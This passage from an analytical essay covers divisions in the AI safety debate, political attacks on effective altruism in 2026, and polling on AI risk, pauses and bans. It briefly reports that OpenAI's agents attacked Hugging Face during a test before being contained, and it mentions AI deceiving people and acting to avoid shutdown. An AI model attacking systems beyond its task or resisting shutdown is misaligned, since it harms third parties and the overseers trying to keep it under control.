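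The charge fits some moderates better. Amodei wants the industry to set its own common standards, and Scott Alexander's fallback plan depends on a few careful companies staying ahead. Vitalik Buterin, who is not an accelerationist, objected to that plan on much the same grounds. Developers of open-weight models also have a specific complaint about shutdown requirements like the one in SB 1047. Moderates can reply that legislators can exempt small companies, as California largely did in SB 53, and that a person's interests don't determine whether a danger is real. Accelerationists have interests too, since they profit from AI's success.

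Fortune (2025) reports David Sacks's claim that effective altruist billionaires have spent $1 billion manufacturing distrust of AI. Sacks cited Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of tech culture, who has documented hundreds of groups that favour strict rules or moratoriums and traced much of their money to a small circle of donors. The funding is real, but that doesn't show it caused the distrust. The donors mostly funded messages about extinction, and Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who study how to talk to the public about AI, concluded that such messages had not mobilised people for long. Concern rose more when people heard about jobs, relationships and mental health.

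### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harm

Researchers in AI ethics study the harm AI already does, such as biased hiring software, mass surveillance and the exploitation of workers. NPR cites Timnit Gebru as an example. She helped lead Google's Ethical AI team until 2020, when she left in a dispute over a paper on the faults of large language models. Many in her field think warnings about extinction draw attention and money away from people AI is hurting now. They criticised the 2023 pause letter for this reason, although it targeted the same companies they distrust.

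*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) collects the criticisms that AI ethics researchers and the alignment camp make of each other. Ethics researchers say the alignment camp consists largely of highly educated white men from affluent backgrounds, who worry about extinction because it is one of the few AI harms likely to reach them. They also accuse the camp of recruiting students for the companies that cause the harm. Holly Elmore says much the same about safety researchers at Anthropic, though unlike most of these critics, she fears extinction.

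The alignment camp replies that fixing biased software while nobody can control the next generation of AI is like rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic. It also objects that its critics often use insults instead of arguments, for example by dismissing language models as "spicy autocorrect".

Bristow and her co-authors consider the quarrel damaging and stress how much the two sides share. Neither side trusts companies to regulate themselves, and both support many of the same laws. Their main factual disagreement is over whether AI agents could escape human control. In 2024 the ethics side thought this unlikely enough to ignore for the foreseeable future. The attack on Hugging Face makes that position harder to defend, but it doesn't prove the alignment side right, because OpenAI contained the agents.

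Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of the distraction claim with 10,800 participants in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. People who had just seen an apocalyptic warning did not care less about present problems, which they should have done if the claim were true. Participants consistently ranked bias, misinformation and job losses above extinction, and according to the University of Zurich, where both researchers work, they remained aware of present threats after seeing the warnings.

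Hoes announced the result with a jibe at "sci-fi doom". As *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* points out, any bias she had would have worked against the finding, which makes it more convincing. The essay argues that one worry about AI usually adds to another, though it notes that people sometimes use one danger to dismiss the rest.

But Hoes and Gilardi's experiments measured what members of the public care about. Their result has no bearing on how institutions divide grants, researchers' time and ministers' attention, which ethics researchers also complain about. A foundation can't spend the same dollar on bias and extinction, even though a person can worry about both. The best evidence for the ethics side is therefore a decision like the British government's in 2025 to end its AI institute's work on bias.

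### How rarely the two fields work together

The rivalry between safety and ethics researchers over money and attention might matter less if they worked together. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how often they do. They gathered 102,329 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at 12 conferences on machine learning, language processing, and AI safety and ethics. They kept papers that used at least one of 114 safety terms, such as "reward hacking", or 102 ethics terms, and then used a language model to discard irrelevant ones. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

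Papers that used only safety terms counted as pure safety, those that used only ethics terms counted as pure ethics, and all others counted as mixed. There were 2,874 safety papers, 2,959 ethics papers and only 609 mixed papers.

Roytburg and Miller then mapped co-authorship among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers. They also shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random and measured the network again to see what chance would produce. The comparison in the first row below is a rough calculation from the sizes of the two groups of specialists.

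| Measure | Result | If field made no difference |
|---|---|---|
| Collaborations that stay within one field | 83.1% | About 50% |
| Pairs of one safety and one ethics author linked within five steps of co-authorship | 16.9% | 21.5% |
| Shortest links between the fields that run through the best-connected 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% |

The first figure, 83.1 per cent, covers fewer people than it seems to. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5 per cent of safety researchers' collaborations and 68.2 per cent of ethics researchers' were with others in their own field. Those two percentages combine to exactly 83.1 per cent if the count omits every collaboration involving an author with a mixed record. Such authors, who had used the vocabulary of both fields, made up 51 per cent of the regular authors in the network. The result therefore shows that specialists in one field seldom write with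 specialists in the other. A single stray keyword was enough to class an author as mixed, so a mixed record doesn't prove that an author was familiar with both fields.

Roytburg and Miller also call the connection between the fields fragile, because so many links run through a few people. The last row of the table gives that claim little support, since nearly as many links ran through the best-connected authors when the labels were shuffled. Most research networks probably depend on prolific authors in this way.

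The study left out preprints, company reports, and the forums where much of the argument about superintelligence takes place. It can't show whether moderates work with ethics researchers more often than radicals do. Roytburg and Miller would like the two fields to build shared tests, such as one that checks whether a model resists attempts to break its safeguards and also treats different groups fairly. A company could run such a test now, so the proposal suits moderates better than it suits people who want the model never to exist.

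### AI as a normal technology

Another group of critics thinks both wings misunderstand how technology spreads. NPR's guide calls this group "AI as a normal technology", a phrase from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, and says it rejects both utopian and dystopian predictions.

On this view, an invention changes little until people reorganise their work around it, which takes decades. Factory owners who bought electric motors gained little until they had redesigned their buildings and retrained their workers. Hospitals and banks will be even slower to hand important decisions to AI, since their mistakes are expensive and the law holds them responsible. Society would then have time to find AI's faults and write rules for it, as it did with earlier technologies. A worldwide ban would be an extreme response to such a gradual change. Moderates who expect only months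 between one generation of AI and superintelligence would be making the same mistake as the radicals.

Both wings can reply that the danger they fear could arise before customers adopt the technology. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, before any hospital or bank had adopted them. AI companies also adopt their own tools much faster than anyone else does, which METR thinks is why Anthropic's research has sped up. If AI systems learn to improve themselves inside a laboratory, slow adoption elsewhere offers little protection.

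Still, some evidence from inside the laboratories favours the critics. AI has sped up coding much more than research as a whole. This dispute depends more on how long the remaining bottlenecks last than on how quickly banks buy chatbots. A supporter of the normal-technology view who expected those bottlenecks to disappear within a year would have good reason to join the moderates or the radicals.

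### "Americanism, not effective altruism"

Sacks was attacking effective altruists in November 2025 while advising Trump, and more of the administration joined in in September 2026. Within days of Amodei's essay, the Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X, over a picture of Trump saluting. Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from "a deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian". Trump told Nvidia's Jensen Huang that the idea of AI taking over was "a hoax". Gold (2026) reported in *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* that by 17 September the administration was casting effective altruists as the enemy in its memes.

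Effective altruism is an easy target. In a 2024 survey of its members, 70 per cent leaned left, about two-thirds were men and the average age was 32, according to Nolan and Forlini (2026). *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* argues that opponents of regulation attack the movement to discredit wider anxiety about AI before that anxiety leads to legislation.

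*Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) describes a memo that soon added detail to the attack. The memo said that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and preferred "shrimp over families", and it named Amodei among the people who built the movement's network. AFP later loosely called it a White House memo. Curi and Caputo report that it circulated inside the White House, but that its author was a political adviser to Trump who didn't work there.

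Amodei has never asked for a pause. He has told interviewers that he isn't a member of the movement, and his sister said in 2025, "I don't identify with that terminology." The attacks came as Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, when investors had reason to worry about the president's hostility. In *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*, the philosopher Peter Singer suggests another motive for the attacks, recalling that in February Anthropic refused to lift its limits on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for weapons that fire without human involvement. If he is right, officials are using a label for people who fear extinction to punish the company for a dispute over surveillance and weapons.

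The label fits Singer badly. The memo calls him an important forerunner of effective altruism and repeats his most controversial remarks on unrelated subjects. He writes that he has never been an AI doomer and has often criticised the movement for paying too much attention to extinction. He cares mainly about poverty and animals. Most effective altruists in the 2024 survey had similar priorities. Sixty-one per cent would have spent the movement's resources on present suffering and 35 per cent on long-term causes, which then included AI safety. GiveWell, which recommends charities to donors, estimates that the $2.6 billion it has directed will save more than 340,000 lives. If the government tells donors that the whole movement is a cult, they may give less to malaria charities, though nobody has shown that this has happened.

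The movement's leaders say the attention has helped them so far. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, pointed to attendance at an October conference in New York and said "we're on an up right now", according to Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026). He added that global health receives much more of the movement's money than AI does. The Center for AI Safety's *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* reports that candidates who favour AI regulation did well in November despite the campaign, although it is unclear how much AI affected the results.

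The harm is easier to see for people who want modest rules and need Republican support to get them. Humans First, a conservative group, got more than 60 Trump loyalists, including Steve Bannon, to back a letter asking Trump to examine and approve the most powerful models before their release. This would be a strong form of testing, and it would let companies continue their work. But the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* reports that effective altruists had helped start the group, so some of Trump's allies suspected it was a front for wealthy donors. They distrusted the people behind the request, and would have been just as suspicious if the group had asked for a voluntary code.

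Evaluators face the same difficulty. The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* describes METR's report on the Hugging Face attack as one step in a planned effort to win a government slowdown. Its evidence is mostly old jobs, donations and accounts on the effective altruism forum. These connections exist, and readers of METR's work should know about them, but they would look the same if people who had worried about AI for years had reacted to the same alarming event without coordinating. The article also says that Jaan Tallinn leads the Future of Life Institute, but its president is Max Tegmark.

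The accord that Trump signed two weeks after the Defense Department's post calls for outside auditors. Many of the people who can examine a frontier model have worked for organisations like METR or taken money from the same donors. A company that would prefer a more lenient auditor now has a political excuse to reject such candidates.

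## What the public thinks

In September 2026, 86 per cent of Americans supported independent safety standards for AI companies, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In another poll that month, 48 per cent wanted to pause the development of more advanced AI. Moderates can cite the first figure and radicals the second. But people who back a proposal when a pollster describes it may not worry much about AI, rank it above other issues, or have heard of the groups that campaign on it.

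### How worried people are

Since 2021, Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The table, from Pew's *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026), shows the share who were more concerned. Each party includes independents who lean towards it.

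| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 37% | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| Republicans | 45% | 45% | 59% | 55% | 50% | 49% |
| Democrats | 31% | 31% | 46% | 46% | 51% | 56% |

Nearly all of the overall rise in concern came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, around the time ChatGPT appeared. Overall concern has hardly changed since, but Democrats are now more concerned than Republicans, the reverse of before. Concern rose from 45 to 63 per cent among liberal Democrats after 2023 and fell by 14 points among conservative Republicans. This gives some support to moderates who fear that AI safety will become identified with one party. Pew surveyed its latest sample of 3,488 adults in June 2026, so the shift came before the Trump administration's September memes about effective altruists.

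Other questions show a more recent rise. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good in daily life rose from 44 to 55 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less*. Gallup found a smaller rise over a similar period, from 31 per cent to nearly 40, as Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports. Pew's question may miss some of this rise, because people who were already more concerned than excited would give the same answer after becoming much more alarmed.

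By the autumn, 64 per cent of Americans in an AP-NORC poll said AI development was "too fast", 27 per cent "about right" and 8 per cent "too slow" (Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026)).

The number of people who fear extinction depends heavily on how strong an answer the pollster counts. Three American polls asked about it within about a month. Quinnipiac counted everyone who was concerned. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) describes a poll for Politico in which Public First, a London research firm, offered several levels of risk. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that Ipsos, polling for ABC News and the Washington Post, asked about a "high risk".

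| Pollster and date | Sample | Answer counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, published 30 September 2026 | US adults | Concerned about a potential threat to human survival | 73% |
| Public First, 13–15 September 2026 | 2,064 US adults | At least a "moderate" risk that AI destroys humanity | 63% |
| Ipsos, 9–13 October 2026 | 2,545 US adults | A "high risk" of human extinction | 33% |

The lowest figure is still a third of the country. It can't be compared with a safety researcher's p(doom), because a respondent who says "high" might mean 10 per cent or 90. Public First found similar fears in Britain, France and Canada, where almost two-thirds of adults saw at least a moderate risk, according to Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*.

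### Jobs, children, data centres and control

Extinction ranked last of the five dangers in the ABC poll. Seventy-three per cent saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, 65 per cent that it would eliminate many jobs, and 62 per cent that people would lose the ability to make their own decisions without it. Economic inequality came fourth, at 54 per cent.

People express more concern about losing control of AI when pollsters don't mention extinction. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten Americans said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted the government to protect workers. A LessWrong reader would take "human control" to mean control over a superintelligence, but other people may just want a person rather than a program to decide whether they get a loan.

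Worry about jobs is the easiest to compare between countries. In June, 71 per cent of Americans expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, up from 64 per cent in 2024 (Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026)). In an April survey by Opinium, six in ten people in Britain thought AI would eliminate more jobs than it created. King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) adds that nearly six in ten agreed with Amodei's prediction that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within five years.

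One person can hold several of these fears at once. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the AP that his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks. He also brought up *Terminator* and said of AI, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it."

There is less polling about children, and the nearest evidence is on schools. In March, 64 per cent of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in education, 10 points more than a year earlier.

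Data centres provoke more opposition than almost anything else about AI. In October, 66 per cent of Americans opposed building new ones in the country and 72 per cent in their own community. Much of this opposition may be about money rather than a wish to stop AI. In an earlier Politico poll, 37 per cent would have supported a data centre in their area, but only 23 per cent if it added $5 a month to their energy bill, and 12 per cent if it added $50. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* reports that more people in that poll named electricity costs as their biggest concern than named jobs.

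### Support for a pause or a ban

Polls have found majorities for very radical demands, though advocates commissioned some of them. The Future of Life Institute published a poll three days before releasing its call for a prohibition. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) is the poll's full report. ControlAI commissioned the older British poll in the table, and the figures for that poll come from Slashdot's *Most Britons Back Ban on 'Smarter-than-Human' AI Models, Poll Shows*. Data for Progress, a left-leaning firm, asked about the bill from Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*.

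| Pollster and date | Sample | Proposal | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov for ControlAI, early 2025 | 2,344 British adults | Ban "smarter-than-human" AI | 60% |
| Bryson Gillette for the Future of Life Institute, 29 September–5 October 2025 | 2,000 US adults | Never develop superhuman AI, or do so only once it is confirmed safe and controllable | 64% |
| Data for Progress, published 9 September 2026 | Over 1,300 likely US voters | Pause advanced AI for now and ban superintelligence permanently | 68% |
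| Public First for Politico, 13–15 September 2026 | 2,064 US adults | Pause to reduce risks, instead of continuing for the benefits | 48% |
| Public First for Politico, same dates | Over 2,000 British adults | The same | 51% |

The Sanders bill drew support from 63 per cent of Republicans and 72 per cent of Democrats, so people in both parties will approve of a permanent ban when a poll offers one. But their support also depends on the other options in the poll. The 64 per cent in the Future of Life Institute's poll combines 30 per cent who said nobody should ever develop superhuman AI with 34 per cent who would allow it once it was confirmed safe, as Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* shows. The institute is a donor to Transformer's publisher.

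Support for a permanent ban was 30 per cent in one poll and 68 per cent in the other. The polls were taken eleven months apart, and one surveyed likely voters while the other surveyed adults in general, but much of the gap probably comes from how the question was asked. Data for Progress asked about the ban and a temporary pause in a single question, so respondents who wanted superintelligence delayed until it was safe had to support both or reject both.

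Campaigners sometimes claim more than their polls support. Hardin reports that when Max Tegmark presented the institute's results, he said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He counted everyone except the 5 per cent who wanted developers to go as quickly as possible. That included about 11 per cent who were content for companies to develop superhuman AI through their normal business processes, which in practice means a race.

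The institute also reports that people who know more about AI want more caution. Among those who scored highest on its knowledge test, 72 per cent wanted superhuman AI delayed or never built, against 49 per cent of those who scored lowest. But the test counted it as correct to say that AI can already deceive people and act to avoid being shut down. People who had absorbed the safety community's warnings would score better, so part of the link between knowledge and caution comes from the choice of questions. People who rated their own knowledge as advanced or expert were more open to unrestricted development.

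Moderate demands are even more popular. In ControlAI's British poll, 87 per cent wanted developers to have to prove their systems were safe before release, 27 points more than wanted a ban. The same people answered both questions at the same time, so differences in date or sample can't explain the gap. Most supporters of the ban must also have supported the milder rule.

Americans told the Future of Life Institute much the same. Seventy-three per cent supported slow, heavily regulated development, and 64 per cent supported an immediate pause until developers had proved the technology safe. At least 37 per cent must have supported both, even though a pause would stop development rather than slow it. Regulating AI like ordinary software was also more popular than the pause. Respondents approved of nearly any policy that sounded careful, so their support for a pause didn't mean they were choosing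 the radicals' policy over the moderates'.

In a mid-September CBS News/YouGov poll of 2,051 Americans, very few wanted to stop AI completely, and most preferred to slow it down. Most also thought the United States had to develop AI faster than China (CBS News, *Will AI harm humans?*, 2026). Together these views are close to Amodei's position, and they suggest that some people who choose a pause when the only alternative is carrying on would choose pacing if it were offered.

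### What happens when a question mentions the cost

Comparing two American polls in detail shows the effect of wording more clearly. Before the Future of Life Institute's pollster asked about superhuman AI, respondents read that it would far exceed the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks, and that many researchers thought it could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks. They also read that supporters promised enormous benefits and critics warned of extreme risks, and they rated a list of reasons on each side. After that, 64 per cent said nobody should develop it, at least until it was confirmed safe.

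In September 2026, Public First asked people whether AI developers should pause to reduce the risks, since AI is already good enough, or continue for the sake of significant benefits. The pause was chosen by 48 per cent, 16 points fewer than in the institute's poll.

Much of that gap comes from undecided respondents. In the Politico poll, 31 per cent wanted to continue and 22 per cent didn't know, while only about 4 per cent seem to have been undecided in the institute's poll. Among those who chose a side, 61 per cent supported the pause and 67 per cent supported the institute's position. The description the institute gave respondents may have helped them decide.

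The remaining gap has several possible causes. Politico's question named a benefit that people would lose, and its pause would not have ended if someone proved the technology safe. The pause also covered all more advanced AI, not just superhuman systems, which would make it harder to accept. Both polls surveyed a similar number of American adults online, though different panels can attract different people. Politico's respondents answered after the attack on Hugging Face and within a week of Jacob Coxon's resignation, which probably made a pause more popular. The wording may therefore have lowered support by more than the two totals suggest.

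An earlier survey by America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, put the same question to the same people twice, so it avoids the problems of date and sample. After considering the threat of China becoming the world leader in AI, 33 per cent wanted policies that would let Americans develop AI as quickly as possible, apparently 14 points more than at first. So the argument persuades some people, but two-thirds still didn't choose the fastest option.

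Other pollsters have asked people to choose between safety and staying ahead. In December 2025, eight in ten American voters preferred careful development to manage the risks, and two in ten preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara, *Voters say go slow on AI development*, 2025). In April 2026, a majority chose stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead (Change Research, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, 2026). In several of the countries Politico surveyed, most people also said falling behind was acceptable for the sake of safety, but almost half of Trump's voters thought the United States should stay ahead even if that meant taking risks, according to Inc. Russia.

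Moderates ask for "careful development" and "stricter rules". These results suggest public support for a testing law, but they don't show whether a majority would still want a ban on superintelligence after hearing that China might build it first. The closest evidence is a YouGov poll from September 2023, commissioned by the AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation. The poll presented the China argument to 1,118 Americans in five different ways, and most rejected it every time, according to Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?* But that was long before the autumn of 2026, when a president was making the same argument every week.

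Loaded questions can also favour regulation. ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) criticises a Blue Rose Research poll that described an economy "already rigged for the elite" before measuring what people thought. ITIF, a Washington think tank usually sceptical of technology regulation, rightly argues that if a question pits workers against corporate profits, most people will side with the workers whatever they think about AI policy.

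### How much the issue matters

In a Fox News poll in May 2026, 40 per cent of American voters said it was extremely urgent for the government to address AI regulation, and 37 per cent said very urgent (Balara (2026), in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). But people seldom call a problem unimportant when a pollster asks about it by itself. To learn whether AI decides votes, a pollster has to ask people to rank it against issues such as the cost of living, health care or immigration. David Shor found that AI's importance to voters jumped in the week Coxon resigned, but that does not show how high AI now ranks.

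In Britain, seven in ten people in the King's College survey were worried about AI's economic effects. But the survey was about AI and work, so it also can't show whether they worry more about other issues, such as rent or hospital waiting lists.

People's behaviour suggests that many of them worry about AI but don't treat it as urgent. In March, 80 per cent of Americans told Quinnipiac they were concerned about AI, but 51 per cent had used it for research, up from 37 per cent a year earlier. In Public First's poll, 51 per cent of British adults wanted a pause, which would amount to about 28 million people. About 300 people joined the London march in February, roughly one for every 90,000 who want a pause.

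### Trust and recognition

The public trusts companies least. In a December 2025 poll commissioned by the campaign group Demand Progress, only 8 per cent of Democrats, 9 per cent of independents and 18 per cent of Republicans trusted them to "adequately prioritize safety" (Common Dreams, *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks*, 2025). Gallup (2026) asked a broader question and found that 27 per cent of Americans trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly, down from 31 per cent in 2025. In Britain, 9 per cent trusted the heads of technology companies to act in the public interest on AI regulation.

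The public doesn't trust governments much more to handle AI. In May 2026, two-thirds of Americans thought their government's policy would certainly or probably fail to ensure that people used AI appropriately (CBS News, *most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately*, 2026). In October, 26 per cent trusted the Democrats more on AI, 19 per cent the Republicans, and 49 per cent neither. This distrust is awkward for both moderates and radicals, since both ask governments to do more about AI.

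Scientists are the group Americans trust most on AI safety. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) found that 69 per cent would most trust guidance from AI researchers at universities or non-profits, or from international bodies, while a fifth trusted nobody. This should help Hinton and Bengio more than Amodei, whose job puts him in the least trusted group. The benefit may vary by party, since a survey of 2,519 American adults in October 2025 found that Democrats and Republicans differed in how far they trusted scientists to keep the public's interests in mind (University of Wisconsin–Madison, 2026).

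"Researchers at non-profits" could describe both METR, which tests models, and MIRI, which wants to shut development down. None of these polls asked whether people trusted campaigners such as PauseAI, or whether they had heard of PauseAI, Anthropic or Yudkowsky. NBC News did ask voters how they felt about AI, alongside institutions and public figures such as Donald Trump, and found that 26 per cent viewed AI favourably and 46 per cent negatively (The Washington Times (2026)). Pollsters could ask about the two wings in the same way. The public's view of the division between moderates and radicals is largely unknown, and many people may not know that the division exists.

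### Opinions, membership and online comments

A poll respondent who supports a pause isn't necessarily part of the radical wing. She may have first heard of the idea a minute earlier, and she may support it because she is worried about her job or her electricity bill. She may support a testing law just as much, be content if Congress passes only that, and vote for a candidate who opposes both. Her answer is still useful to campaigners, because a politician who backs a pause can reasonably expect little anger from her. But it doesn't mean that she shares Yudkowsky's beliefs, would help Stop AI block a doorway, or would give money to either of them.

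Online reactions are even weaker evidence. Transformer took the approving comments about the attack on Altman's house as a sign that frustration was more widespread than the safety community realised. Representative polls do show frustration, but the comments can't show how many people approve of the attack. People who found it horrifying or uninteresting had little reason to reply, users tend to see the posts that get the most reactions, and some of the commenters were probably joking.

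Collecting more responses doesn't make a self-selected sample representative. When Live Science asked its readers whether AI should be allowed to surpass human intelligence, 1,787 replied, more than in Quinnipiac's March poll. Forty-six per cent said AI development must stop now, according to Live Science's *'There's no shoving that genie back in the bottle'*. CBS News, which weighted its sample to resemble the American population, found very few people who wanted AI stopped completely. The questions differed, but the science website's readers who chose to respond are also an unusual group. To find out how many people approve of attacking an AI executive, a pollster would have to ask a representative sample, including people who never commented.
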